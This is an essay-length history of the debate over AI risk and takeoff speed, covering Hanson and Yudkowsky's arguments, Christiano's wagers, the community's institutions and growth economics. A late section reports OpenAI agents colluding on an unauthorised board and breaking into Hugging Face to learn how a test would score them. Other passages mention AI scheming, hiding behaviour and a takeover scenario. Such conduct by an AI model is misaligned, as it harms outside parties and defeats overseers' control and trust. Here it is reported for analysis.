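The high score shows that a critic could do well under LessWrong's voting system, at least one who wrote at length and in terms the members respected. Karnofsky later decided that he had underestimated the risk. He went on to lead Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest funder and gave money to the same institute. Muehlhauser, who had answered Karnofsky's critique, left the institute in 2015 to work with him.

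### *Superintelligence* and the passage into universities and companies

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached readers beyond the online forums. It gathered arguments from two decades of mailing lists, blogs and papers into a book from Oxford University Press, which made them easier for academics to cite. Most of the book concerns a single AI that gets far enough ahead to control the future. One chapter considers a world of many competing AIs and discusses the replacement of horses by machines, falling wages and income from capital, much as Hanson had.

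Elon Musk recommended the book that August, writing that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and the next year he helped found OpenAI. Many AI researchers were less impressed. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who answered, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% expected it later than that, and 25% said it would never arrive. Etzioni concluded that the experts did not see a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that he had asked only about timing. Someone who expects superintelligence in forty years may still think it dangerous and want to start preparing.

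Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded a centre for safety research at Berkeley in 2016. In the same year Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with several colleagues. They described the old worries as faults that researchers could study in experiments. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision, which is a small-scale version of the problem of Hibbard's smiley faces.

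Universities made the subject respectable, but they could not pay for the largest experiments. Transformer estimated that the computing needed to train a leading model in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Universities could also withdraw their support, as Oxford did when it closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024.

Companies offered money, computers and, at first, a good deal of freedom. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement before becoming one of its critics, argued in Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that the leading AI companies grew directly out of it. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, for instance, had long been involved in the movement when they co-founded DeepMind. Torres also thought that without the movement's ideas almost nobody would now be talking about human-level AI. That goes too far,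 since Good had made the main argument by 1965 and the prospect of profit would have attracted companies eventually, but the movement's ideas may well have made this happen sooner.

From about 2022 the companies restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. The Extropians had been able to keep their discussions from their employers, but many of the best-informed people in the debate now needed an employer's approval to publish.

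### The Effective Altruism Forum and the Alignment Forum

The Effective Altruism Forum opened in 2014 for people trying to work out where money or effort would do the most good. Writers there had to show that work on AI risk deserved support more than malaria nets or animal welfare did. They usually judged a problem by how important, tractable and neglected it was, a test that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours promoted. The last criterion accounts for diminishing returns, a standard idea in economics. Forum members therefore used economic reasoning constantly to choose between causes, but seldom to predict how AI would affect an economy.

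The test can also count against AI safety. Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist who studies the community, pointed out in Overthink's podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the subject is no longer neglected. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into it through his FTX Future Fund. Ahmed said some computer science professors used its grants to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and never looked into the ideas behind the funding. The fund dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt that November.

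LessWrong's developers launched the Alignment Forum for specialists in 2018. Only members can post there directly, but their posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone can comment. Transformer reports that applicants need "significant trust" from existing members. They can earn it by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, but working on alignment for a living is not enough. The result is fast, detailed discussion among people who know the background. But an economist with a published model of AI and growth would still have to start on LessWrong, and few economists would see a reason to do that.

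Academic economists wrote for one another, in working papers that colleagues read and cite before a journal accepts them. To be taken seriously, an author needs a formal model or data and has to show how the work fits into the existing literature. A LessWrong author needs none of this, but has to withstand many comments within days.

Some people worked on both the economic and the safety sides. Hanson, the only academic economist among them, was also a research associate at Bostrom's institute, and *The Age of Em* (2016), his book on an economy of brain emulations, had the same publisher as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace, who had written for Overcoming Bias, ran a LessWrong reading group on *Superintelligence* and helped start AI Impacts, which collects evidence on the speed of AI progress. Tom Davidson built growth models for Open Philanthropy. Paul Christiano, who wrote on the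 forums and on his own blog, moved to OpenAI, then to a research centre he founded, and then to a US government office that sets AI standards.

### Preprints, podcasts and X

By the early 2020s much of the argument had moved again, to preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and to Twitter, now X. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in AI is like three years elsewhere. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, said people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts. He added that this weakens the incentive to submit to conferences, since a researcher's standing depends largely on likes.

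Ideas from these sites also reached academic work. For *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024), Murray Shanahan used a prompt posted on LessWrong to get a chatbot to discuss its own consciousness. He then began a second conversation with a prompt adapted from a post on X.

Some of the discussion moved to podcasts, which suited people who could talk for hours. In February 2023 the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless interviewed Yudkowsky, who told its startled hosts that he expected everyone to die. Hanson later appeared on the show to explain why he disagreed. In 2008 the two could quote each other's exact words and ask what they meant, but on the podcast each explained his views to hosts who were new to the subject.

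### Studies of the community

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had noticed that people who worried about superintelligence came to academic events but formed a close-knit group. When the FTX money arrived, she and four colleagues at Princeton began to study how the group worked. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

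They found that these activities support one another. A student might join a reading group, read *Superintelligence*, follow the forums, take a job at an AI company on the community's advice, and spend evenings reading research that other members have posted. In the Overthink interview, Ahmed said that members mostly came from computer science, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy and had read the same few books. Members posted research without peer review and quickly built on one another's work. Most of the people she interviewed were earnest, and some told her they liked the community but did not share all its ideas.

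This is good evidence of how beliefs spread within the group, but it does not show that the beliefs are wrong. Economists also share textbooks, conferences and funding sources, and the study has no comparison group. It appeared in a special issue whose editors wanted to publish work on power in AI that had struggled to get published elsewhere. Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, told Hendrix that the contributors had peer-reviewed one another's papers, much as the people in the study mostly check each other's work.

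Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a different divide, between safety researchers and people who study present harms such as biased algorithms. They used keywords and a language model to select the 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had written with whom. Of the collaborations, 83.1% stayed within one camp, compared with about half at most if authors had paired up at random. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the camps.

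The two fields are separate, but less so than this suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. The study also leaves out preprints and forums, where safety researchers hold much of their discussion, and does not cover economists, who mostly publish elsewhere. The gap is old, though. *Creating Friendly AI* cited hardly any of the relevant work in philosophy and psychology, and in January 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on the subject to cite.

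### The charge of insularity

Transformer makes the fullest case that the field is too closed. Researchers, funders and company staff often live in the same few neighbourhoods and are one another's friends and partners. Much of the field's money comes from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which since January 2024 has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI. Transformer discloses in the article that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder.

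The worry is that people who already expect dangerous AI will be too quick to see signs of it. The article cites a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its users, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. They were too busy, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. On the Effective Altruism Forum itself, *Disciplined iconoclasm* argues for academic publishing as a way out of this insularity, and cites the philosopher David Thorstad on blogs' lack of rigour.

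Defenders reply that journals are too slow and that peer review in computer science is poor, since overworked reviewers increasingly have ChatGPT write their reviews. They can also point out that outsiders avoided the field. Krueger says that until recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion.

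These are fair reasons not to wait for a journal, but outsiders can check a preprint too, and they seem to do so rarely. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine seriously discussed their own limitations. Navaie coded this small pilot sample alone, and it included no ordinary machine-learning papers, which might have done no better.

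Another defence is that members of the community do not all think alike. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews with safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, found more disagreement than outsiders might expect. When the results appeared on LessWrong as *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a reader objected that most of the 17 worked for AI companies, Open Philanthropy, or its close allies and grantees. People in the same circle can disagree about many things and still share the assumptions an economist would question first.

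### Old members and new venues in 2026

On 9 January 2026, four veterans of the Extropians list (Max More, Natasha Vita-More, Anders Sandberg and Yudkowsky) met online to argue about AI again. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer is openly pro-AI, compared the meeting to a revival festival. Max More argued that ageing is killing everyone alive and that advanced AI could help stop it. Yudkowsky had used much the same argument against Bostrom in 1998.

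Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project, because nobody can see how present-day systems reach their answers. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it, and he would count it a success if humanity survived, even if that took a conventional war. Others preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to the perfect one he demanded. They also hoped that humans and AIs could coexist peacefully through trade and mutual concessions. This is close to Hanson's position, although Mindplex did not name him as a speaker.

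By then, other people were making the case in more official settings. Employees of AI companies published an open letter in July 2026, and the Associated Press reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. An open letter carries weight because of who signs it, and a Council briefing because of the speaker's position, whereas Yudkowsky had needed no position to get a hearing on the Extropians list.

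## The dispute over speed since 2011, and the record so far

When the 2008 debate ended, Hanson and Yudkowsky had not agreed on any event that would show one of them to be wrong. Their predictions differed mostly about the last few years or weeks before superintelligence. Over the next decade they restated the question several times, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned part of it into a numerical test. By October 2026 there was also a record to compare with the old claims.

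### The live debate at Jane Street

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a New York trading firm. The motion was that whoever first had an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The wording was clearer than anything in 2008 because it was about who would control the new world, not how fast that world would grow. Hanson told the audience that economic growth might well become much faster, and disputed only "how local that rate of change might start," according to the transcript in his and Yudkowsky's book.

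Yudkowsky defended a scenario he called "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team has some deep insights, combines them with published research and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. Hanson compared this to a James Bond villain, or to Captain Nemo, who invents submarines and undersea cities with a few helpers on an island. He said that one place had very rarely got so far ahead in real history. He still thought the chance was worth somebody's time, and that Yudkowsky was a good person to work on it.

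They spent much of the evening discussing how many insights such a team would need. Yudkowsky argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of it is probably junk, and the rest must describe the whole body. By that measure, the brain is less complicated than Windows Vista. He guessed that researchers still lacked about ten major insights into intelligence, and certainly not a thousand.

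Hanson thought most of the brain's power came from its contents. He compared the brain to New York, where the roads and pipes are often in the wrong places. Someone could build a better-designed city in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city is good when many people are already in it doing particular things. He also said that if a group of people with improved brains lived alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them, because it has everything that people have learned and passed on.

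Yudkowsky's figure limits how much information it takes to build a brain that can learn, but not how much the brain must then learn. Both men could therefore be right, and the outcome would depend on how quickly a machine could learn what people already know. Yudkowsky expected it to learn most of this from the internet. He also pointed out that his laptop ran at about two billion cycles a second and his brain at about two hundred. A mind like ours running a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and cover the time since Socrates in less than a day. Hanson answered that everybody else would have fast computers in their basements too.

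Yudkowsky complained that Hanson kept switching between the objection that nobody could build a machine that learned so much faster than people and the objection that many groups would build it together. The complaint was fair, since the first objection is about computer science and the second depends on how well firms keep secrets. Yudkowsky said that companies either publish their research or keep it to themselves, and that he knew of no group of rivals who traded research only among themselves. Hanson replied that a software firm that moves to Silicon Valley accepts that departing employees will take its secrets with them, because it learns other firms' secrets in the same way.

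An audience member asked whether a computer with social skills might talk the others into a revolution. Hanson said that most software is "quite socially compliant". He said a chimpanzee may do a task for a couple of hours and then one day smash everything, but software does that less often. He added that he would not want to buy any software that did, and Yudkowsky declined to comment.

Before the debate the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40, and afterwards it favoured Hanson by 33 to 32, although Hanson's total had fallen by seven. Hanson called this a "win" and added that contrarians usually win such votes. A LessWrong reader commenting on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* pointed out that twenty people had voted the first time but not the second, which is more than the six-vote change in the margin.

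### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to put the dispute in terms economists could use. A mind can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He wanted each side to express the returns it expected from this as a curve, and then say which curves the historical record had ruled out. This was a large change from 2008, when he had said his method could not supply numbers.

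The report contains more evidence than calculation, and most of the evidence is hard to interpret. Human brains are three to four times as large as those of chimpanzees. Natural selection kept favouring bigger brains, so Yudkowsky argued that the benefits of additional brain tissue must have continued to outweigh its drawbacks. If the returns had fallen off sharply, brains would have stopped growing. But our ancestors may have needed bigger brains mainly to outwit one another. In that case the extra tissue could have greatly helped individuals survive and reproduce without making anyone much better at designing tools, let alone minds.

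Science seems to be evidence for the opposite view, because the number of scientists has grown many times over while the rate of discovery has not kept pace. Yudkowsky thought this was due more to the limits of people than to the limits of thinking, since a thousand scientists can exchange ideas only by talking and writing, which is slow, whereas a single mind a thousand times larger would not have that problem. He may have been right, but nobody could test this in 2013.

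Chess programs should be an easier case, because players have an exact rating scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose that doubling a program's computing power adds 60 points. A rise from 2,800 to 2,860 looks like a steeply diminishing return because it is only about 2%, but it also multiplies the odds of beating any given opponent by about 1.4, which seems good. Whether returns diminish therefore depends on what the ability is for. Hanson raised the same difficulty in 1998 when he proposed measuring intelligence by income.

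Hanson remained unpersuaded after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. His 2014 post *I Still Don't Get Foom* repeated his objection that most innovations are small. By August 2017, when he wrote *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, many people worked on AI risk, but he found that almost nobody was still examining how likely a local explosion was. He thought the possibility of one remained the main reason to work on the problem so early. Without it, he expected people to handle badly behaved AIs much as they handle badly behaved organisations.

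Hanson was right that the field had grown much faster than the argument supporting it. But he was wrong to treat a local intelligence explosion as the only good reason to start early, and Christiano soon gave another reason.

### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Its predecessors had learned partly from records of human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

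Yudkowsky wrote within days that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and got a stronger player. In the 2008 debate, Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than design. He had also expected an AI project to depend on components from many firms, but AlphaGo Zero was simpler than its predecessors and came from one laboratory. In about two years, programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to being far better than any human, without redesigning themselves. Yudkowsky admitted he would have bet against progress that fast.

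Hanson replied that computer science had produced many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks. Programs sort lists better than anyone can, and linear regression, a standard statistical technique, predicts better than people do from the same figures. None of these tools had brought machines close to doing everything a person does. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but doubted that it was the last, or nearly the last, that AI would need.

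Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about Go, but it does not extend easily to other subjects. A computer can simulate Go perfectly, so it can generate as many practice games as it needs. Chemistry and contract law cannot be learned this way, through self-play from a page of rules. DeepMind had also discarded only what people knew about Go, and kept what other researchers had published about neural networks. Nor did DeepMind stay far ahead of other laboratories, since Facebook released a comparable program, with its code, in May 2018, about seven months after DeepMind's paper.

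### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

In his February 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Anything more abrupt is a fast takeoff. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy now grows at about 3%.

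Two invented sequences of yearly growth show the difference.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 10% | 16% | 22% | 30% | 45% | 70% | 100% |
| Fast takeoff | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 20% | 100% |

In the first sequence, output doubles over years 1 to 4, well before it doubles in year 7 alone. In the second, it grows by only 35% in the four years before the final doubling. "Slow" is misleading for the first sequence, in which the world economy grows tenfold in seven years, compared with less than threefold in the second. Christiano stressed that AI changes the world sooner in a slow takeoff, because the weaker systems that come first already have enormous effects.

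Under the test, Hanson's 2008 forecast falls near the border between slow and fast. He expected the economy to take about three years to go from the first noticeable change to doubling every year. If growth rose smoothly over those three years, output would have roughly doubled in the four years before growth reached that rate.

Christiano argued for a slow takeoff mostly on economic grounds. Before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, somebody will build one that is slightly worse. That AI will already be worth a great deal, so many companies will compete to build and sell it, and they will have found most of the easy improvements before the best system arrives. Hanson had made much the same argument with his imaginary company UberTool. Christiano also answered Yudkowsky's favourite comparison, the sudden rise of humans over chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting for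 the ability to invent things, so a large and easy improvement in that ability could go unused for millions of years. Companies are less likely to overlook such an improvement because they are trying to build useful machines.

He still saw risks. People would see the danger coming and could learn from weaker systems, but they might have only a few years to do so, while the economy, politics and armies were all changing. Any company or country that held back would also lose ground to its competitors. And people could still lose control gradually, as he had described in 2019, without any one project taking over.

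Before this essay, people who expected AI to advance gradually, with many competitors, usually belonged to the economic side and worried less about AI risk. Christiano, like Hanson, reasoned from growth rates, investment and competition, but he spent his career on alignment. Many safety researchers came to agree with him, so from then on much of the argument about speed took place within the safety camp.

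### The 2021 conversations

Yudkowsky thought Christiano was wrong, and in the autumn of 2021 his institute arranged a series of written conversations between him and other researchers. In one, he divided his old claim into parts. He was most confident that an AI well above the mathematician John von Neumann's level would be able to improve itself to superintelligence. He thought the threshold might be lower, perhaps below an ordinary person's level in some respects, but he was less sure of this. He distinguished self-improvement from the possibility that AI might improve very quickly just because companies built bigger systems. He acknowledged that the AI of the 2010s had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had defended against Hanson.

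Yudkowsky's debate with Christiano was mainly about what the world would look like before AI became able to take over. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress in any area where many people were competing for money, so he expected AI to visibly transform the economy first. Yudkowsky doubted this because he thought regulation and habit would keep AI out of much of the economy, such as building houses and treating patients, until an AI was powerful enough not to need permission.

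They then had surprising difficulty finding something to bet on. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: programmers of fairly ordinary ability earning $10 million a year, companies spending $10 trillion to train one model, and the world economy doubling in four years before the world ended. Christiano did not expect the first two either. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he put the chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045 at 25%, provided that the cause was automation. But Yudkowsky could win this bet before 2045 only when the world was visibly about to end, and winning would then be of little use to him. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, but found none that would be settled in time.

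Yudkowsky's theory made few predictions of its own about the years before the takeoff, so ordinary experience could do little to support it or count against it. This does not make the theory false, since someone may know that a dam will break without knowing how the water will look the week before.

### The Olympiad wager

The one clear disagreement Christiano and Yudkowsky found was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether an AI built before one of the Olympiads of 2022 to 2025 could win a gold medal at it under the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem,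 usually problem 6.

No money was involved. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, because he had thought this twice as likely as Christiano had. An observer who trusted the two men equally beforehand would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI won, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a 92% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Readers objected that a factor of two was far too much for a question on which neither man had spent more than a few hours. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind very much.

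Christiano had competed in the Olympiad in 2008. He first thought a gold medal was out of reach by 2025, and raised his estimate only after looking at old problems and the scores needed for a medal. He later called this a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are, on the page of a prediction market about the wager, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He also wrote detailed rules there, which required the AI to solve enough problems completely and barred its builders from adjusting it after seeing the questions or reporting the best of a hundred attempts.

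In July 2024 a Google DeepMind system scored 28 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of gold. People had to translate the problems into a formal language for it, and it took two to three days. It solved problem 6, which only five contestants had managed. Even without the time limit, this result would not have met the condition in Christiano's 4% claim, which was that an AI would solve the hardest problem. His rule counted problem 3 as the hardest when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as they were in 2024, and the system failed problem 3.

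A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems for 35 points out of 42, exactly the score needed for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that it worked from the ordinary wording of the problems within the time limit. The contest's coordinators graded the answers but did not check how the system had produced them. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model, whose answers three former medallists had graded for the company. Neither system solved problem 6, a hard combinatorics problem. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that results like these mean little unless outsiders know how much time, help and selection went into them.

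Christiano conceded the wager. His other prediction held, as did one part of his reasoning, which was that a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems that needed a new idea. But he had expected any gold medal to come from a more traditional theorem-proving program in a lucky year, and instead two general language models won gold in the same week.

He had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, or by somewhat less if the hardest problem remained unsolved. He had also said that few people had been investing in theorem proving, so a surprise there would not contradict his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. If anything, two companies reaching the same score within days counts against the idea that one project would get far ahead. Yudkowsky won a bet about how soon AI would be good at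 mathematics, but the result barely changed the dispute about takeoff.

### The old claims and the record to October 2026

The following table gives the main claims of 2008 and 2011 that the record bears on.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Who will be ahead? | Many projects that buy from and copy one another | Possibly one project with ideas that the others lack |
| What makes an AI capable? | A great deal of knowledge and many small improvements | A few deep insights into design |
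| Which machines come first? | Probably copies of human brains | AI that programmers design |
| What happens when AI improves AI? | The gains spread and the whole economy grows faster | Little at first, then an explosion in one place |
| Will the machines obey? | Mostly, because nobody will buy those that don't | Not unless somebody first works out how to give them the right goals |

So far there have been many projects. OpenAI's GPT-4 had no clear equal for about a year after March 2023, but later leads have been shorter. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 7 September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed both before the end of the month. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that models anyone can download trailed the best models by about three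 months on average. Hanson expected something close to this, with ideas leaking through publications, departing employees and the products themselves.

Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that these rankings cover only models outsiders can test. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders may not have seen the strongest systems. A three-month lead is also small only if a takeoff lasts longer than that.

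Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right about what makes an AI capable. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was an important insight, but Google's researchers published it in 2017 and every competitor could use it. Most of the later progress came with far more computing power and data. Yudkowsky had said at Jane Street that he did not think AI was a matter of "throw warm computers at the problem." In 2026 four American companies planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital, according to Tom's Hardware. Hanson was right that a capable machine would need an enormous amount of knowledge, but wrong to put so much hope in Cyc, where people typed the knowledge in. Language models absorbed it from text, much as Yudkowsky had told the Jane Street audience a machine would. But he had also expected the machine to become superintelligent soon afterwards,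 and that did not happen.

Hanson's clearest error was expecting brain emulation, which nobody is close to achieving, to arrive before designed AI. Yudkowsky's scenario for how an AI could gain power has held up little better. At Jane Street he suggested that an AI might work out how proteins fold, order some by email and use them to build its own technology. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction, which gave biologists a very useful tool. AlphaFold was a specialised program with no plans of its own, so it does not test his fear, but it shows that a company can reach one step of his scenario without the others following.

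Progress has been quick without any obvious break. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability, and found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen at a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year. People who expect gradual change can point to the steady rise, while those who expect progress to feed on itself can point to the acceleration. The index doesn't support much more than that for either side, because its units are as arbitrary as those of a chess rating.

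#### AI's share of AI research

The intelligence explosion Yudkowsky described begins when AI does most of the work of improving AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and had an obvious interest in the result. It did not find that the pace of its progress had doubled for any sustained period.

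Those two findings are consistent. If a machine did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, the machine would have to do half of the work instantly. Yudkowsky had used the same reasoning in 2008 to explain why Engelbart's mouse had not taken over the world, so the absence of a doubling is not evidence against him. If the machine's share had kept growing as it did between February and August, it would soon have reached the range where his theory does make a prediction. But the last tenth of the work could take much longer to automate than the first nine tenths, which is roughly what an economist would expect.

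An outside test suggests that AI agents still can't do some of the hard part of research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original researchers rejected both results. The test covered only two projects, and better models have appeared since.

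#### Agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be working separately on a test of hacking skills, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test would score the agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

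Hanson's 2011 remark that software rarely behaves like a wild chimpanzee now looks less convincing. The agents had no grand aim, but they worked together to break into another company's property for a goal their makers had not intended. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had warned of that kind of indifference since about 2000. The size of the group is also consistent with Yudkowsky's fear that AIs would cooperate more readily with one another than with people.

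An economist can point out that the agents did not take lasting control of anything, that people outside OpenAI noticed them within days, and that the company suffered some of the consequences. It paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported, and a US senator opened an inquiry. In the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky had predicted that developers who caught an AI plotting would find an excuse to carry on. OpenAI did pause, which is better than he expected, but it then resumed. He had also predicted that more capable AIs would learn to hide such behaviour, and if he is right, a year without reported incidents would not be reassuring.

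#### Claims that nobody can judge yet

Christiano's test has no result yet, because world output has not doubled within any four-year period, let alone within one year. Growth remains near its old rate despite the spending on AI. A slow takeoff could still begin with several years of growth above 10%, and the economy would look much as it does now until shortly before a fast one.

No one can yet say whether self-improvement has a threshold. People still choose the research goals and check the results, so nobody has observed a project in which machines do nearly all the work. If such a project appears, observers can watch whether its lead shrinks, as Hanson would expect, or grows, as Yudkowsky would. If Yudkowsky is right, they may have very little time to do so.

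## Growth economists take up advanced AI, 2015 to 2026

In the years after Hanson announced his model of machine workers in 1998, few other academic economists wrote about a possible singularity. William Nordhaus of Yale, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, tested the idea in a 2015 working paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He asked what signs would appear in ordinary economic statistics if cheap computing were about to make growth explode.

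The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch to something when it becomes cheaper. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to everything else. If the elasticity is 2, people use four times as much computing relative to other things and spend twice as much on it. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only about 1.4 times as much and spend about 30% less. With an elasticity above 1, computing gradually comes to make up most of the economy, and growth speeds up as computers improve. Below 1, computing becomes a minor expense, and growth comes to depend on whatever computers cannot do.

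Nordhaus derived seven tests from this. If a singularity were approaching, for example, productivity growth should be accelerating and the owners of capital should be getting a larger share of income. Five of the tests failed. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of all capital were both rising, but so slowly that the economy would need about a century to reach the threshold. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

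These are good tests for the kind of change Hanson expected, which spreads through the whole economy. They are much weaker tests for the kind Yudkowsky expected, in which little happens until machines do nearly all the work of improving machines.

### The loop from output to ideas

For most of history, more food allowed more people to live, more people had more ideas, and some of those ideas produced more food. The economist Michael Kremer used this loop in 1993 to explain why population growth had sped up over thousands of years. The loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. An economy can still turn extra output into machines, but no longer into extra researchers.

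AI that can do people's jobs, including research, would close the loop again, because firms can buy it. Suppose machines do all the work and their number doubles in 15 years. If technology stayed the same, every later doubling would also take 15 years, because twice as many machines produce twice as much. But some of the machines do research. If their research improves technology by 20% with each doubling, the next doubling would take 12.5 years and the one after about 10.4. Because each doubling takes a sixth less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 90 years, and the number of machines would in theory become infinite by then.

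Tom Davidson examined this argument in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. People who extrapolate from the last 150 years don't expect this, but those who extrapolate from the last ten thousand expect growth to accelerate. Davidson did not think either record could settle the question, so he looked at the models economists use to explain growth. Many of them produce explosive growth once capital can replace labour, and he thought there was at least a 10% chance of it happening this century.

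Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek surveyed the scattered models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, which they have revised several times since 2020. They found that the effect on growth depends heavily on what AI replaces. If machines take over the production of goods but not research, growth may rise to a new steady rate. If they take over research as well, growth can keep accelerating.

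In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but that nobody could be confident explosive growth would happen. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, report that the two gave explosive growth by 2100 roughly even odds, provided that somebody builds AI able to replace human labour broadly.

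### Superintelligence in a growth model

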